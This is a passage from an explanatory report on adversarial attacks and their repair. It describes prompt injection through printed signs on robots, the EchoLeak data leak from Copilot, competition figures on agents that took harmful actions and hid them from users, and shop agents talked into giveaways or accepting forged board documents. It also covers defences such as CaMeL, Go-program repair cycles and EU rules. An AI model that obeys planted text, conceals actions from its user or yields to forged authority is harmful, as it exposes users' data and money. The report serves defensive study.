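A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens. For an email agent, the sequence contains the developer's instructions (d), the user's request (u) and outside text the agent has fetched (e), such as an incoming message. In the policy notation used earlier, the agent takes action a with probability π(a | d, u, e). Anyone who can write part of e can change the probability of any action, including actions the user never asked for.

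Databases once had a similar weakness, because attackers could type commands into web forms that asked for a name. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no separate channel for data. Developers can put markers around outside text and train the model to give it less authority, but this only makes the model less likely to obey planted instructions. Willison (2025) quotes the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, who argue that attackers can imitate any marker and claim any level of priority. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that such attacks can probably never be ruled out, according to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*.

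An agent cannot ignore all outside text when it decides what to do. If a user asks it to pay an invoice, it has to get the amount and the account number from the invoice. It needs to use those details without following any instruction in the invoice to make a second payment, and a model that receives everything as one stream of text has to use judgement to tell the two apart.

Planting text also takes much less preparation than altering images. Attackers cannot guess which pattern of pixels will mislead a vision network, so they need the model itself, a copy or a surrogate to calculate one. But any model trained to follow instructions responds to ordinary language, so attackers can write a planted instruction without studying the target. Testing the instruction first still improves the odds, and attackers can often test it on the target's own model because many agents run on models that anyone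 can rent or download. However, outsiders usually cannot see the agent's prompt, tools or filters.

### Signs written for robots to read

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether printed words could redirect robots that use a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input. The team, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University, attacked three research programs. One chooses a roof for a drone's emergency landing. Another, CloudTrack, helps a drone find a vehicle that matches a description. The third, DriveLM, picks a driving action after answering questions about pictures from a car's cameras. Each ran on either GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model, or InternVL2.5 8B, a much smaller model that anyone can download.

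The attackers could query the models but not see inside them, which the paper calls black-box access and the Go study called gray-box. They also knew the prompt the robot gave its model. A second language model proposed wordings for the sign, and a search program chose among them and adjusted the colours. The program looked for one sign that worked across many pictures, because an attacker would not know exactly where the robot's camera would be.

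Each figure in the table is the share of cases in which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows cover pictures that the search had not used, and the last two cover tests with a small robot vehicle and printed signs.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing, simulated pictures | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
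| Drone search, simulated pictures | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving, street photographs with signs added digitally | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot vehicle, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL often gave the attacker's preferred answer even without a sign, so its results should be compared with the no-sign columns. In the driving test, the sign added only 18 percentage points, and the paper's reported margins of about 15 points either way overlap. The evidence that signs redirected GPT-4o is much stronger. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was easier to redirect because it is better at reading text, which is otherwise a useful ability. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and newer ones may behave differently.

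Press accounts of these results differ in emphasis. heise online's *Manipulated Road Signs* stresses that InternVL was more robust, while The Decoder leads with the highest rates and gives 95.5% for the drone search. The paper's introduction also gives that figure, but its results table for the pictures used in the search gives 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL. InternVL was therefore no more robust than GPT-4o at this task on those pictures.

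Only one test followed the model's answers through a whole flight, and it took place in a simulator. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it went to the other roof, which was covered in debris, in 92% of runs when a sign was placed there. For the robot vehicle, the researchers placed a second vehicle in its path and photographed the scene from the robot's camera in different positions and lighting, so the rates for that test appear to count wrong commands, not collisions. Whether a wrong command causes a crash depends on how long the robot acts on it before taking another image, much as sign memory mattered in commercial cars.

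The choice of words mattered more than the appearance of the sign. With well-chosen words in plain black and white, the landing attack on GPT-4o worked 25.5% of the time, compared with 6.3% for optimised colours and poorly chosen words. Optimising both raised the rate to 72.8%. An ordinary adversarial pattern without words was also tried in the landing test, using full access to a different model. It raised the error rate from 0% to 10% when it covered 5.5% of the picture, and to 40% when it covered 64%. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that words can redirect such a system where a pattern of practical size does little.

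In one driving example, GPT-4o noted that the robot could hit something if it moved forward, but then took the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe and gave the wrong command. This differs from the failures in earlier sections, in which the software misjudged a distance or missed an object.

Some of the signs contained only false claims, with no instructions. The one in the drone search labelled a civilian car as a police car, and the one in the landing test described the dangerous roof as safe. A filter that looks for instructions would not necessarily catch such signs. People fall for false labels too, but they would be much less likely to believe a sign that described a visibly crowded roof as safe.

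### An email that leaked files

Planted text has also worked against a widely used product. In June 2025, the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their company's emails and files. To exploit the flaw, an outsider only had to email an employee. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, its search could bring up that email along with confidential documents. The planted text could then make Copilot put confidential information in a link that the employee's software loaded automatically, which sent the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

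Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said it knew of no affected customers. The planted instructions had got past a filter Microsoft used to detect them. But the attack also required Copilot to have private files and a stranger's text in the same prompt, and a route for sending data out. Removing either condition would have stopped the leak, even if the model still followed the email's instructions.

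### How often planted instructions succeed

The public competition described earlier, in which 464 people attacked 13 models, gives a broader measure. Dziemian and colleagues count 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. The scenarios covered agents that used tools such as email, wrote code or operated a graphical interface. Each contestant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read during an ordinary task. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and left it out of its final reply to the user.

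The published rates count only attacks in which the agent took the harmful action and concealed it from the user, so they are lower than the rate at which agents were misled. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those cases, which gives its overall rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, concealed the action in 23.7% of the cases in which it took it. Its overall rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. An attack that the user notices may still do damage, since a payment or a deleted file can be hard to reverse.

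Even against Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro they succeeded in all 37. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so contestants did not run out of attacks that worked. One contestant's 63 nearly identical attacks together succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attacks. Dziemian and colleagues compared the rate at which attacks succeeded against each model with the model's score on a test of hard science questions. They found a correlation of −0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2. The researchers think a developer's training methods matter more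 than a model's general ability.

Some differences between these tests and real use raise the attack success rates, and others lower them. Contestants knew more than most real attackers would, but had only one turn, so they could not respond to what the agent did. Most of the models ran without the extra reasoning that many products use. In a later test on Kimi K2, saved attacks worked 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it, so reasoning seems to make attacks slightly less successful.

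*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest that tested 22 models in March and April 2025 but mixed planted instructions with attacks typed directly into the chat. The newer competition now runs regularly. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its organisers held rounds through August 2026 and have since opened a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents in commercial use. Results from that contest should better indicate the risk to customers.

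Developers publish their own measurements in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) took the Claude figures below from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5. The GPT-5.6 figures come from an August update summarised in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
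|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Instructions planted for a coding agent | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Instructions planted for a coding agent | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions planted in material the agent reads | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Instructions planted in material the agent reads | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Instructions planted in material the agent reads | 2.94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A user's direct attempt to override the rules | About 0.05% |

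The table shows a fivefold improvement between two Claude models in one setting. It also shows that planted instructions succeeded about 75 times as often as direct attempts against the same OpenAI model, but OpenAI generated the direct attacks separately, so the gap may partly reflect how strong each set was. The table does not show that Claude is safer than GPT-5.6, because the two companies used different attacks and tasks.

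Developers report that their later models have improved further. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external test of planted instructions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Repeated attempts can raise even a low success rate, as they did when Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface. Anthropic's coding test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If each attempt has a 0.41% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 is 1 − 0.9959^200, or about 56%. The real chance is probably lower, because they are unlikely to be independent. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in more than 30% of test cases when attackers had ten attempts.

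### Customers who talk an agent round

Someone an agent is supposed to listen to can also persuade it to make bad decisions. Such persuasion differs from a planted instruction in where the text comes from. A customer who asks a shop for a discount is using the shop as intended, but the sender of an email telling an agent to forward private messages has no right to give that order.

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. They called the experiment Project Vend and the agent Claudius. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked over Slack to customers, most of them Anthropic employees, while people restocked the shelves.

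Customers talked Claudius into handing out many discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all of its customers qualified for its employee discount, Claudius announced it would end the discounts, but resumed them within days. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Persuasion caused only part of the loss, since Claudius also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests.

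In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the shopkeeping agent better tools for tracking costs and added another agent as its chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items fell by half. But the chief executive agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it gave out more refunds and store credit. It was built on a similar model and evidently shared some of the shopkeeping agent's weakness. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to fixed procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

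The Wall Street Journal then tried a version of the agent in its newsroom, where about 70 journalists tested it. One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine, after which it made everything free for a time. Another told it that charging for goods broke a company rule. The agent also agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 as marketing and gave it away. The machine lost more than $1,000 during the trial.

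The Journal's trial also produced a case that falls between persuasion and planted instructions. After the organisers added a supervising agent, a reporter gave the agents forged documents in which a company board suspended the supervisor's authority and stopped all sales for profit. The agents eventually accepted the documents, and prices went back to zero. The reporter was a legitimate customer, but no customer had the authority to make these changes. The agents needed a way to check who was entitled to change the rules, not just whether the text came from a user or from outside.

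Both trials involved people having fun with an experimental shop, and the losses were small, so the trials are weak evidence of how often customers would cheat a commercial agent. But they show that people can manipulate such an agent through conversation without technical knowledge, and that a long exchange gives them many chances to try.

### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Developers who defend agents often assume that the model will sometimes obey the wrong person, and try to keep such mistakes from leading to harmful actions. The shop, for example, could use ordinary software to refuse any sale below cost. Arguments about Soviet vending machines would not affect that rule, because the software does not read the conversation. But the rule would also prevent sensible exceptions, such as clearing stock that is about to expire.

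Restricting which tools an agent can use can reduce the risk from planted text. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues tested this in *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat. With GPT-4o and no defence, planted instructions succeeded in about 58% of cases. In one defence, before reading any outside text, the model chose the tools it needed for the user's request, and the software withheld the rest. This reduced the attacks' success rate to about 7%. Without attacks, the agent completed 73% of its tasks with the defence and 69% without it.

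A detector for planted instructions cut the attack rate almost as far, to about 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed only 41% of its ordinary tasks. Withholding tools was the better defence in this test, but it cannot help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as it did in 17% of the test cases. For example, an agent allowed to reply to email can also send a reply that gives away a secret. The attacks were not tailored to the defences, so both defences might do worse against an attacker who had studied them.

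Another safeguard is to ask the user to approve any action that is hard to undo, such as a payment. How well this works depends on what the user sees. In the competition, successful attacks usually left no trace in the agent's final reply, and Dziemian and colleagues note that the full logs are too long for people to inspect effectively. If the model writes the approval request, planted text can distort it too. It is safer for ordinary software to display the recipient and the amount directly.

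Frequent requests for approval also take up time and may teach people to click "yes" by habit. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the agent's requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not prove carelessness, but someone who has just approved many harmless actions can easily miss a bad one. Anthropic also found that limiting the files and network connections available to the agent cut approval requests by 84% in its own use, because the agent no longer needed to ask about actions that could do little damage.

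The most thorough approach keeps trusted and untrusted text apart. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and researchers from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes a system called CaMeL that uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads outside text but cannot use tools, and can return only the information that the plan asked for. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from and checks every action against a set of rules.

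Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in a colleague's last email. The plan is to find the email, extract the address and send the report. Planted text in the email cannot add a step, because the model that wrote the plan never received the email's text. The planted text could still supply a false address. But the software records that the address came from an email, so a rule can require the user's approval before the report goes to anyone outside the company.

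CaMeL completed 77% of the *AgentDojo* tasks with these protections, compared with 84% for an agent without them. It also processed nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive. It is least useful for open-ended requests, such as "deal with whatever is in my inbox", because nobody can write the plan without reading the messages first. The guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the content of its answers, so a misleading email can still produce a misleading summary.

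Robots in public places are harder to protect by separating trusted instructions from other text, because strangers sometimes give them instructions they ought to follow. Burbano and colleagues point out that self-driving cars already struggle with road workers who direct traffic using signs. A car that ignored all such text would be less useful and sometimes less safe, but a car has no practical way to verify everyone who holds up a sign. They conclude that the agent must assess whether an instruction suits its surroundings and its task. GPT-4o failed to do this when its output mentioned the risk of a collision but still directed the robot to go ahead.

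A check outside the language model may therefore be more dependable. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, that a plan can make sense in words and still be physically unsafe, so checking the wording is not enough. In the openpilot simulation, emergency braking with its own sensor prevented every accident that errors in distance would have caused. Such a brake does not read signs, so it could stop a robot from driving into an obstacle regardless of what was written on a sign, but it could not help a drone identify which car belongs to the police.

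## Whether a weakness can be repaired once it is found

An independent brake or a permission limit contains the damage from a model's mistake but does not correct the mistake. Developers would rather correct it, and they usually try to do this by training the model on attacks that have succeeded against it.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make a model's average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has made the most harmful change allowed to each example:

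minimise over w: E[ max over ‖d‖ ≤ e of L(f_w(x + d), y) ]

Here f_w is the model with weights w, and E is the average over the training examples. The inner part is the attacker's problem from the start of this report, and the outer part is the developer's. In practice, the developer alternates between searching for a harmful change to each example and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on the changed examples.

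The result depends on how good the search for attacks is. Suppose a developer has to choose between three sets of weights, with these invented losses:

| Weights | No attack | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training leads to A. If the developer's search finds only attack 1, adversarial training leads to B, which looks very robust in the developer's own tests but is as weak as A against attack 2. If the search finds both attacks, adversarial training leads to C, which is the safest choice but performs worst when nobody attacks.

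Image recognition has gone through several rounds of repairs and new attacks. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of robustness guarantees, describes how researchers used adversarial training to stop attacks computed in a single step, and attackers responded by computing them in several steps.

An attack on a Go program is a whole way of playing, and finding one can take hundreds or thousands of days of computing on a single processor, so developers can practically train against only a few. In other respects, Go should be easier to defend than image recognition. Only a limited number of moves are legal, and perfect play is both the strongest and the hardest to exploit, so making a program more robust need not make it weaker.

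### Practising on hand-made positions

KataGo's developers began to repair the ring weakness in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-written positions that contained rings. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other kinds of ring.

The repair worked against the attack it was meant to stop. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a KataGo network from May 2023, playing without search, beat the original ring adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%).

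Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested whether the repair would hold against new attacks (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). Their team overlaps with the one that found the ring attack, and they used the same training method and gray-box access. Their main target was the strongest KataGo network of December 2023, which never lost to the original adversary.

One new adversary beat this network in 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, well above the 64 at which the researchers consider it superhuman. Training the adversary took 6% as much computing as training KataGo. It won without rings, by setting up a position in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit. KataGo played as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position made that recapture illegal, and a group of the adversary's stones that should have died survived.

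A KataGo developer examined this "gift attack" and discussed it in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their work. Switching to a different version of the repetition rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions. The rule almost never matters in ordinary games, even when the same shape of stones appears, so the network had probably learned to ignore it.

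Attacks that build rings of stones also still worked. Tseng and colleagues retrained an earlier ring adversary until it won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developers added positions from both new attacks to the training data in February 2024. The researchers responded with an adversary that builds larger rings, and it won 56% of games against a May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

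### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions cover only what people think to include, so Tseng and colleagues automated the process, starting from the unrepaired KataGo. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. While KataGo was training, it played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so that it would still play well in normal games.

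With a little search, the final version of KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries in the series. The ninth adversary, trained against this version, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. It had used 26% as much computing as its victim.

To test how such a program would fare against an attacker who took no part in the process, the researchers trained a separate adversary from an early stage of the original attack. This adversary had never played any of the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the computing used to train its victim, and it too captured rings.

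That percentage makes the attack seem to need less computing than it did, because the victim's total includes all the computing KataGo used to learn Go, which was far more than the defence used. Within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Defending against a known attack takes little computing, but the defender has to prepare for attacks that nobody has found yet.

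All the adversaries in the series used rings, which varied in size, position and the shape of the stones inside them. People find these differences minor and can defend against each version about equally well, but KataGo had to learn the versions more or less separately. According to KataGo's developer, this may be because the features of a ring combine into an enormous number of situations. A ring may or may not contain a safe interior space, may be racing to capture a neighbouring group, and may enclose a group that is alive, dead or undecided. Self-play explores the equivalent situations for ordinary groups fairly well, but little of what KataGo learns from them seems to carry over to rings.

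### Changing the network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to the ring attack used, or probably used, convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points on the board layer by layer. If this design caused the weakness, a different one might remove it. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, in which any point can draw directly on information from any other point.

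At 65,536 visits, the new program lost 78% of games to a ring adversary retrained against it. Even without retraining, the original adversary won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits. Convolution is therefore not necessary for the weakness. However, the program was easier to beat than KataGo. The researchers estimated that it needed 32,768 visits to reach the level of top human players, and they trained it for only 563 V100 GPU-days, compared with at least 15,881 for the original KataGo.

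Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more encouraging results with ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. Their 24 test positions came from games published by Wang's team and already contained rings. The original ring adversary played each position 30 times against ResTNet and 30 times against a purely convolutional network, for a total of 720 games against each network. It won 70.44% of its games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against ResTNet.

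The adversary had been trained to beat KataGo and was not retrained against ResTNet, so this was not an adaptive attack. A version of KataGo trained on hand-made positions did even better on the equivalent test, never losing to the original adversary, but it then lost most of its games to new ones. The comparison still suggests that ResTNet handles rings of stones better than a similar convolutional network. ResTNet also outplayed that network in ordinary games, so the improvement did not make it weaker overall.

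Both networks in the ResTNet test learned from a million human games, and the convolutional one still did badly, which is some evidence against Tseng and colleagues' suspicion that self-play causes the weakness. Rings are presumably rare in human games too, so a lack of examples may matter more than whether the games came from humans or self-play.

### Current versions of KataGo

KataGo has since adopted transformers itself. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer misreadings in complicated fights. These improvements don't show how the new networks would do against an adversary trained to beat them. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024.

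In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat a recent version of KataGo by two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). Shin had a two-stone handicap, and the match tested ordinary strength, so it is not evidence about rings.

In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says the program now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions that it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because some combination of a large enough ring and unusual surroundings will still defeat the network. The network seems to need examples of nearly every variation, while people can often grasp the idea from a few.

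Judging most positions correctly protects a system much less against an adversary than against an ordinary opponent. If KataGo misjudged one ring position in a thousand, an ordinary opponent would hardly ever reach a misjudged one by chance, but an adversary that had found one could steer every game towards it.

### What the repairs achieved

The new attacks were mostly weaker than the original one, which won 97% of games against the unrepaired KataGo at 4,096 visits.

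| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring adversary | 512 | 81% |
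| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

More search greatly weakened some of these attacks. The separately trained adversary won four games in five when its victim searched with 512 visits, but only one in 25 when the victim used 4,096. Its training then stalled, after 1,401 days of computing. The original adversary, by contrast, went on to beat opponents that searched heavily once it had learned the basic trick.

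Even 65,536 visits per move are practical for some users. Wang and colleagues estimated that ten million visits take a little over an hour on good consumer hardware, and at that rate 65,536 take roughly 25 seconds. But someone who relies on KataGo's quick evaluations gets much less protection than someone who can wait for each move.

The repairs also made the attacks harder for people to copy. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes Kellin Pelrine's attempts to reproduce them by hand against the December 2023 network. The gift attack worked when KataGo used no search, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win with one new ring attack at 512 visits. The larger ring was easier, and Pelrine won with it at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

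The defences made attacks harder but not impossible. Whether that is enough depends on the attacker's resources and on how much success is worth to them. None of the programs that Tseng and colleagues defended met their stricter standard, which is that a robust program should not make game-losing mistakes that a person would avoid.

A few weaknesses do allow a complete repair, as the rule against early passing showed. Nobody has found an equally simple rule for rings.

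### Guarantees for small changes

With a mathematical guarantee, developers would not need to try every attack. Randomised smoothing provides one for classifiers. The developer makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. For an image, the noise added to each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation s.

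Suppose the classifier gives answer A for a share pA of the noisy copies and the next most common answer, B, for a share pB. An attacker then cannot change the overall answer with any alteration smaller than

R = (s/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For example, 90% of the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

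The formula works because an alteration of size r shifts all the noisy copies by r/s standard deviations. Even if the boundary between the two answers lies in the worst possible place, A's share is at least Φ(1.28 − r/s) and B's is at most Φ(−1.28 + r/s). These bounds are equal when r/s reaches 1.28, at r = 0.64.

The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value. On a scale from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white changes its red, green and blue values by 1 each, so the size is √3, or 1.73. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a change that large, even to a single pixel. A sticker that turned 1,000 black pixels white would make an alteration of size 55 or so, about 85 times the limit.

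The guarantee does cover changes that are tiny everywhere. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 values, and a change of size 0.64 spread evenly over them alters each by 0.0037, slightly less than one step on the usual scale of 256 shades.

Developers cannot easily raise the limit. With the same noise, a guarantee of 1.73 would require the classifier to give the same answer for about 99.97% of the noisy copies. Adding more noise increases s but makes the picture harder to recognise, which lowers pA. The method is also slow, because the developer has to estimate pA by running the classifier many times on each input. And it guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, even if that answer is wrong.

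Guarantees based on the size of a change are even harder to apply to Go or email. One extra stone can change which move is best, and one extra word can reverse a message's meaning, so a program should respond to some very small changes. Such a guarantee would not distinguish those changes from an attack.

### Defences for language models

Language models have no comparable guarantee for planted text in general, so their developers mostly rely on testing. The results depend on whether testers tailor their attacks to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences against planted instructions and against users' attempts to obtain forbidden answers. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The group adapted its attacks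 to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

The researchers automated their attacks with a program that repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the defended model's response and used the score to improve the next proposal. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand.

Two of the defences try to keep a model focused on its user's request. One marks trusted text with special symbols, and the other repeats the request after the outside text. Attack success rates were as low as 1% for a fixed set of known attacks, but an automated search adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. People in the competition found 265 successful attacks on the marking method and 178 on the repetition method.

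These results show that the original tests were too weak, but not how often a commercial product would fail. The researchers tested each defence alone, whereas a product may combine several and monitor for repeated attempts. They also gave the attacker a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take.

Some of the 12 defences had trained the model on existing attacks, which leaves the same gap as training KataGo on known rings. Training an attacker and a defender together, as in the nine rounds of Go, may do better. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) tested this on requests for harmful answers. Two automated methods that write readable attacks succeeded 45.0% and 48.8% of the time against the original model, but 7.2% and 10.0% against the trained one. The success rate of a third method,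 which often produces nonsense strings, fell from 61.6% to 25.3%.

Those are substantial improvements, and the attacks ran directly against the defended model. But the testers used general attack methods that other researchers had already published. Nasr and colleagues warn against relying on such methods unless the tester adapts them to the defence, so a determined attacker might do considerably better.

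*AutoDojo* (2026) is a system for testing agents' defences against planted instructions. Developers can retrain a detector on the attacks it generates, but the system can then search for attacks that get past the retrained detector. The defences that held up best, including CaMeL, limited where an agent could get the details of an action. Like the rule against early passing in Go, they don't need to recognise an attack, so rewording the attack does not get around them.

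### Larger models and more time to think

KataGo was already superhuman at Go when the ring attack beat it, so its example gives little reason to expect that progress in AI will fix these weaknesses without special effort.

Making a model larger seems to help more when developers also use adversarial training. Researchers at FAR.AI, the non-profit behind much of the Go work, reported in 2024 that larger language models were not consistently more robust by default, but needed fewer examples of an attack to learn to resist it. In the competition on planted instructions described earlier, a model's general ability was also a poor predictor of its resistance to attack.

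The evidence on thinking time is more favourable. OpenAI researchers reported in January 2025 that letting the company's o1 models reason for longer reduced the success of many kinds of attack, with some important exceptions. The later test on Kimi K2 found only a small benefit.

Attacks on Go programs suggest that extra search helps most when a mistake's consequences appear soon. The gift attack relies on a mistake that becomes obvious two or three moves later, so a modest amount of search usually finds it. A ring of stones may look safe until long after the last chance to save it, so the program has to search much further ahead. Longer reasoning should similarly help an agent notice that a payment has nothing to do with its task, but the agent can't determine by reasoning alone whether a plausible account number is genuine. Some systems also have very little time for extra computation,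 such as a self-driving car approaching a junction.

### Repair after release

KataGo could not change while Tseng and colleagues attacked it, but the organisation that runs a deployed system can watch for attacks, update the system or switch it off. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that change while an attacker is still trying to find a weakness.

Lantz's *Go Lives* records a player's account of an informal repair process for KataGo, in which people post positions it misreads to an online group and developers like to use them for training. This works because a Go player can see the error and has no reason to hide it, whereas an attacker who had found a way to rob an email agent would keep it secret.

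When attacks are hard to notice, better monitoring helps far more than faster repairs. Suppose, in a simple model, that attackers need 40 days to find a new attack after each repair, and the developer needs 10 days to notice the attack and repair the system again. Attackers have a working attack for 10 days out of every 50, or 20% of the time. If the attack instead goes unnoticed for 60 days before a 10-day repair begins, they have one for 70 days out of every 110, or 64% of the time. Halving the repair time to 5 days would lower that only to 62%.

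The speed of a repair also depends on who controls the software. Microsoft could fix the Copilot flaw on its own servers for every customer at once. A copy of KataGo downloaded in 2022 still has the ring weakness until its user installs a newer network. Many cars can receive updates over the air, but their makers first have to check that a change hasn't made the car worse at something else, because it could introduce a fault that occurs more often than the original weakness.

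If no repair is ready, the operator can withdraw the system. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. Cruise then stopped driverless service across the United States. Nobody had attacked the car, but stopping service would also work against an attack that affected a whole fleet. A model that people have already downloaded is much harder to withdraw.

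### Legal duties to repair

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, to resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, it requires measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks, including adversarial examples. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

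The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through its vehicle approval rules. When the EU updates those rules, it is supposed to take the Act's requirements into account.

Cars fall under two United Nations regulations that the EU and many other countries apply. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles for cyberattacks, including after sale, and to deal with threats within a reasonable time. Regulation 156 requires them to manage software updates safely and to check whether an update affects anything regulators have approved. In the EU, both have covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States doesn't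 use this approval system and relies largely on recalls.

It is less clear how Regulation 155 applies to an altered road sign. The regulation concerns threats to a vehicle's electronic components, and a sticker on a stop sign doesn't break into them. A regulator could treat the vehicle's error as the result of a cyberattack or as an ordinary safety defect, which falls under different rules.

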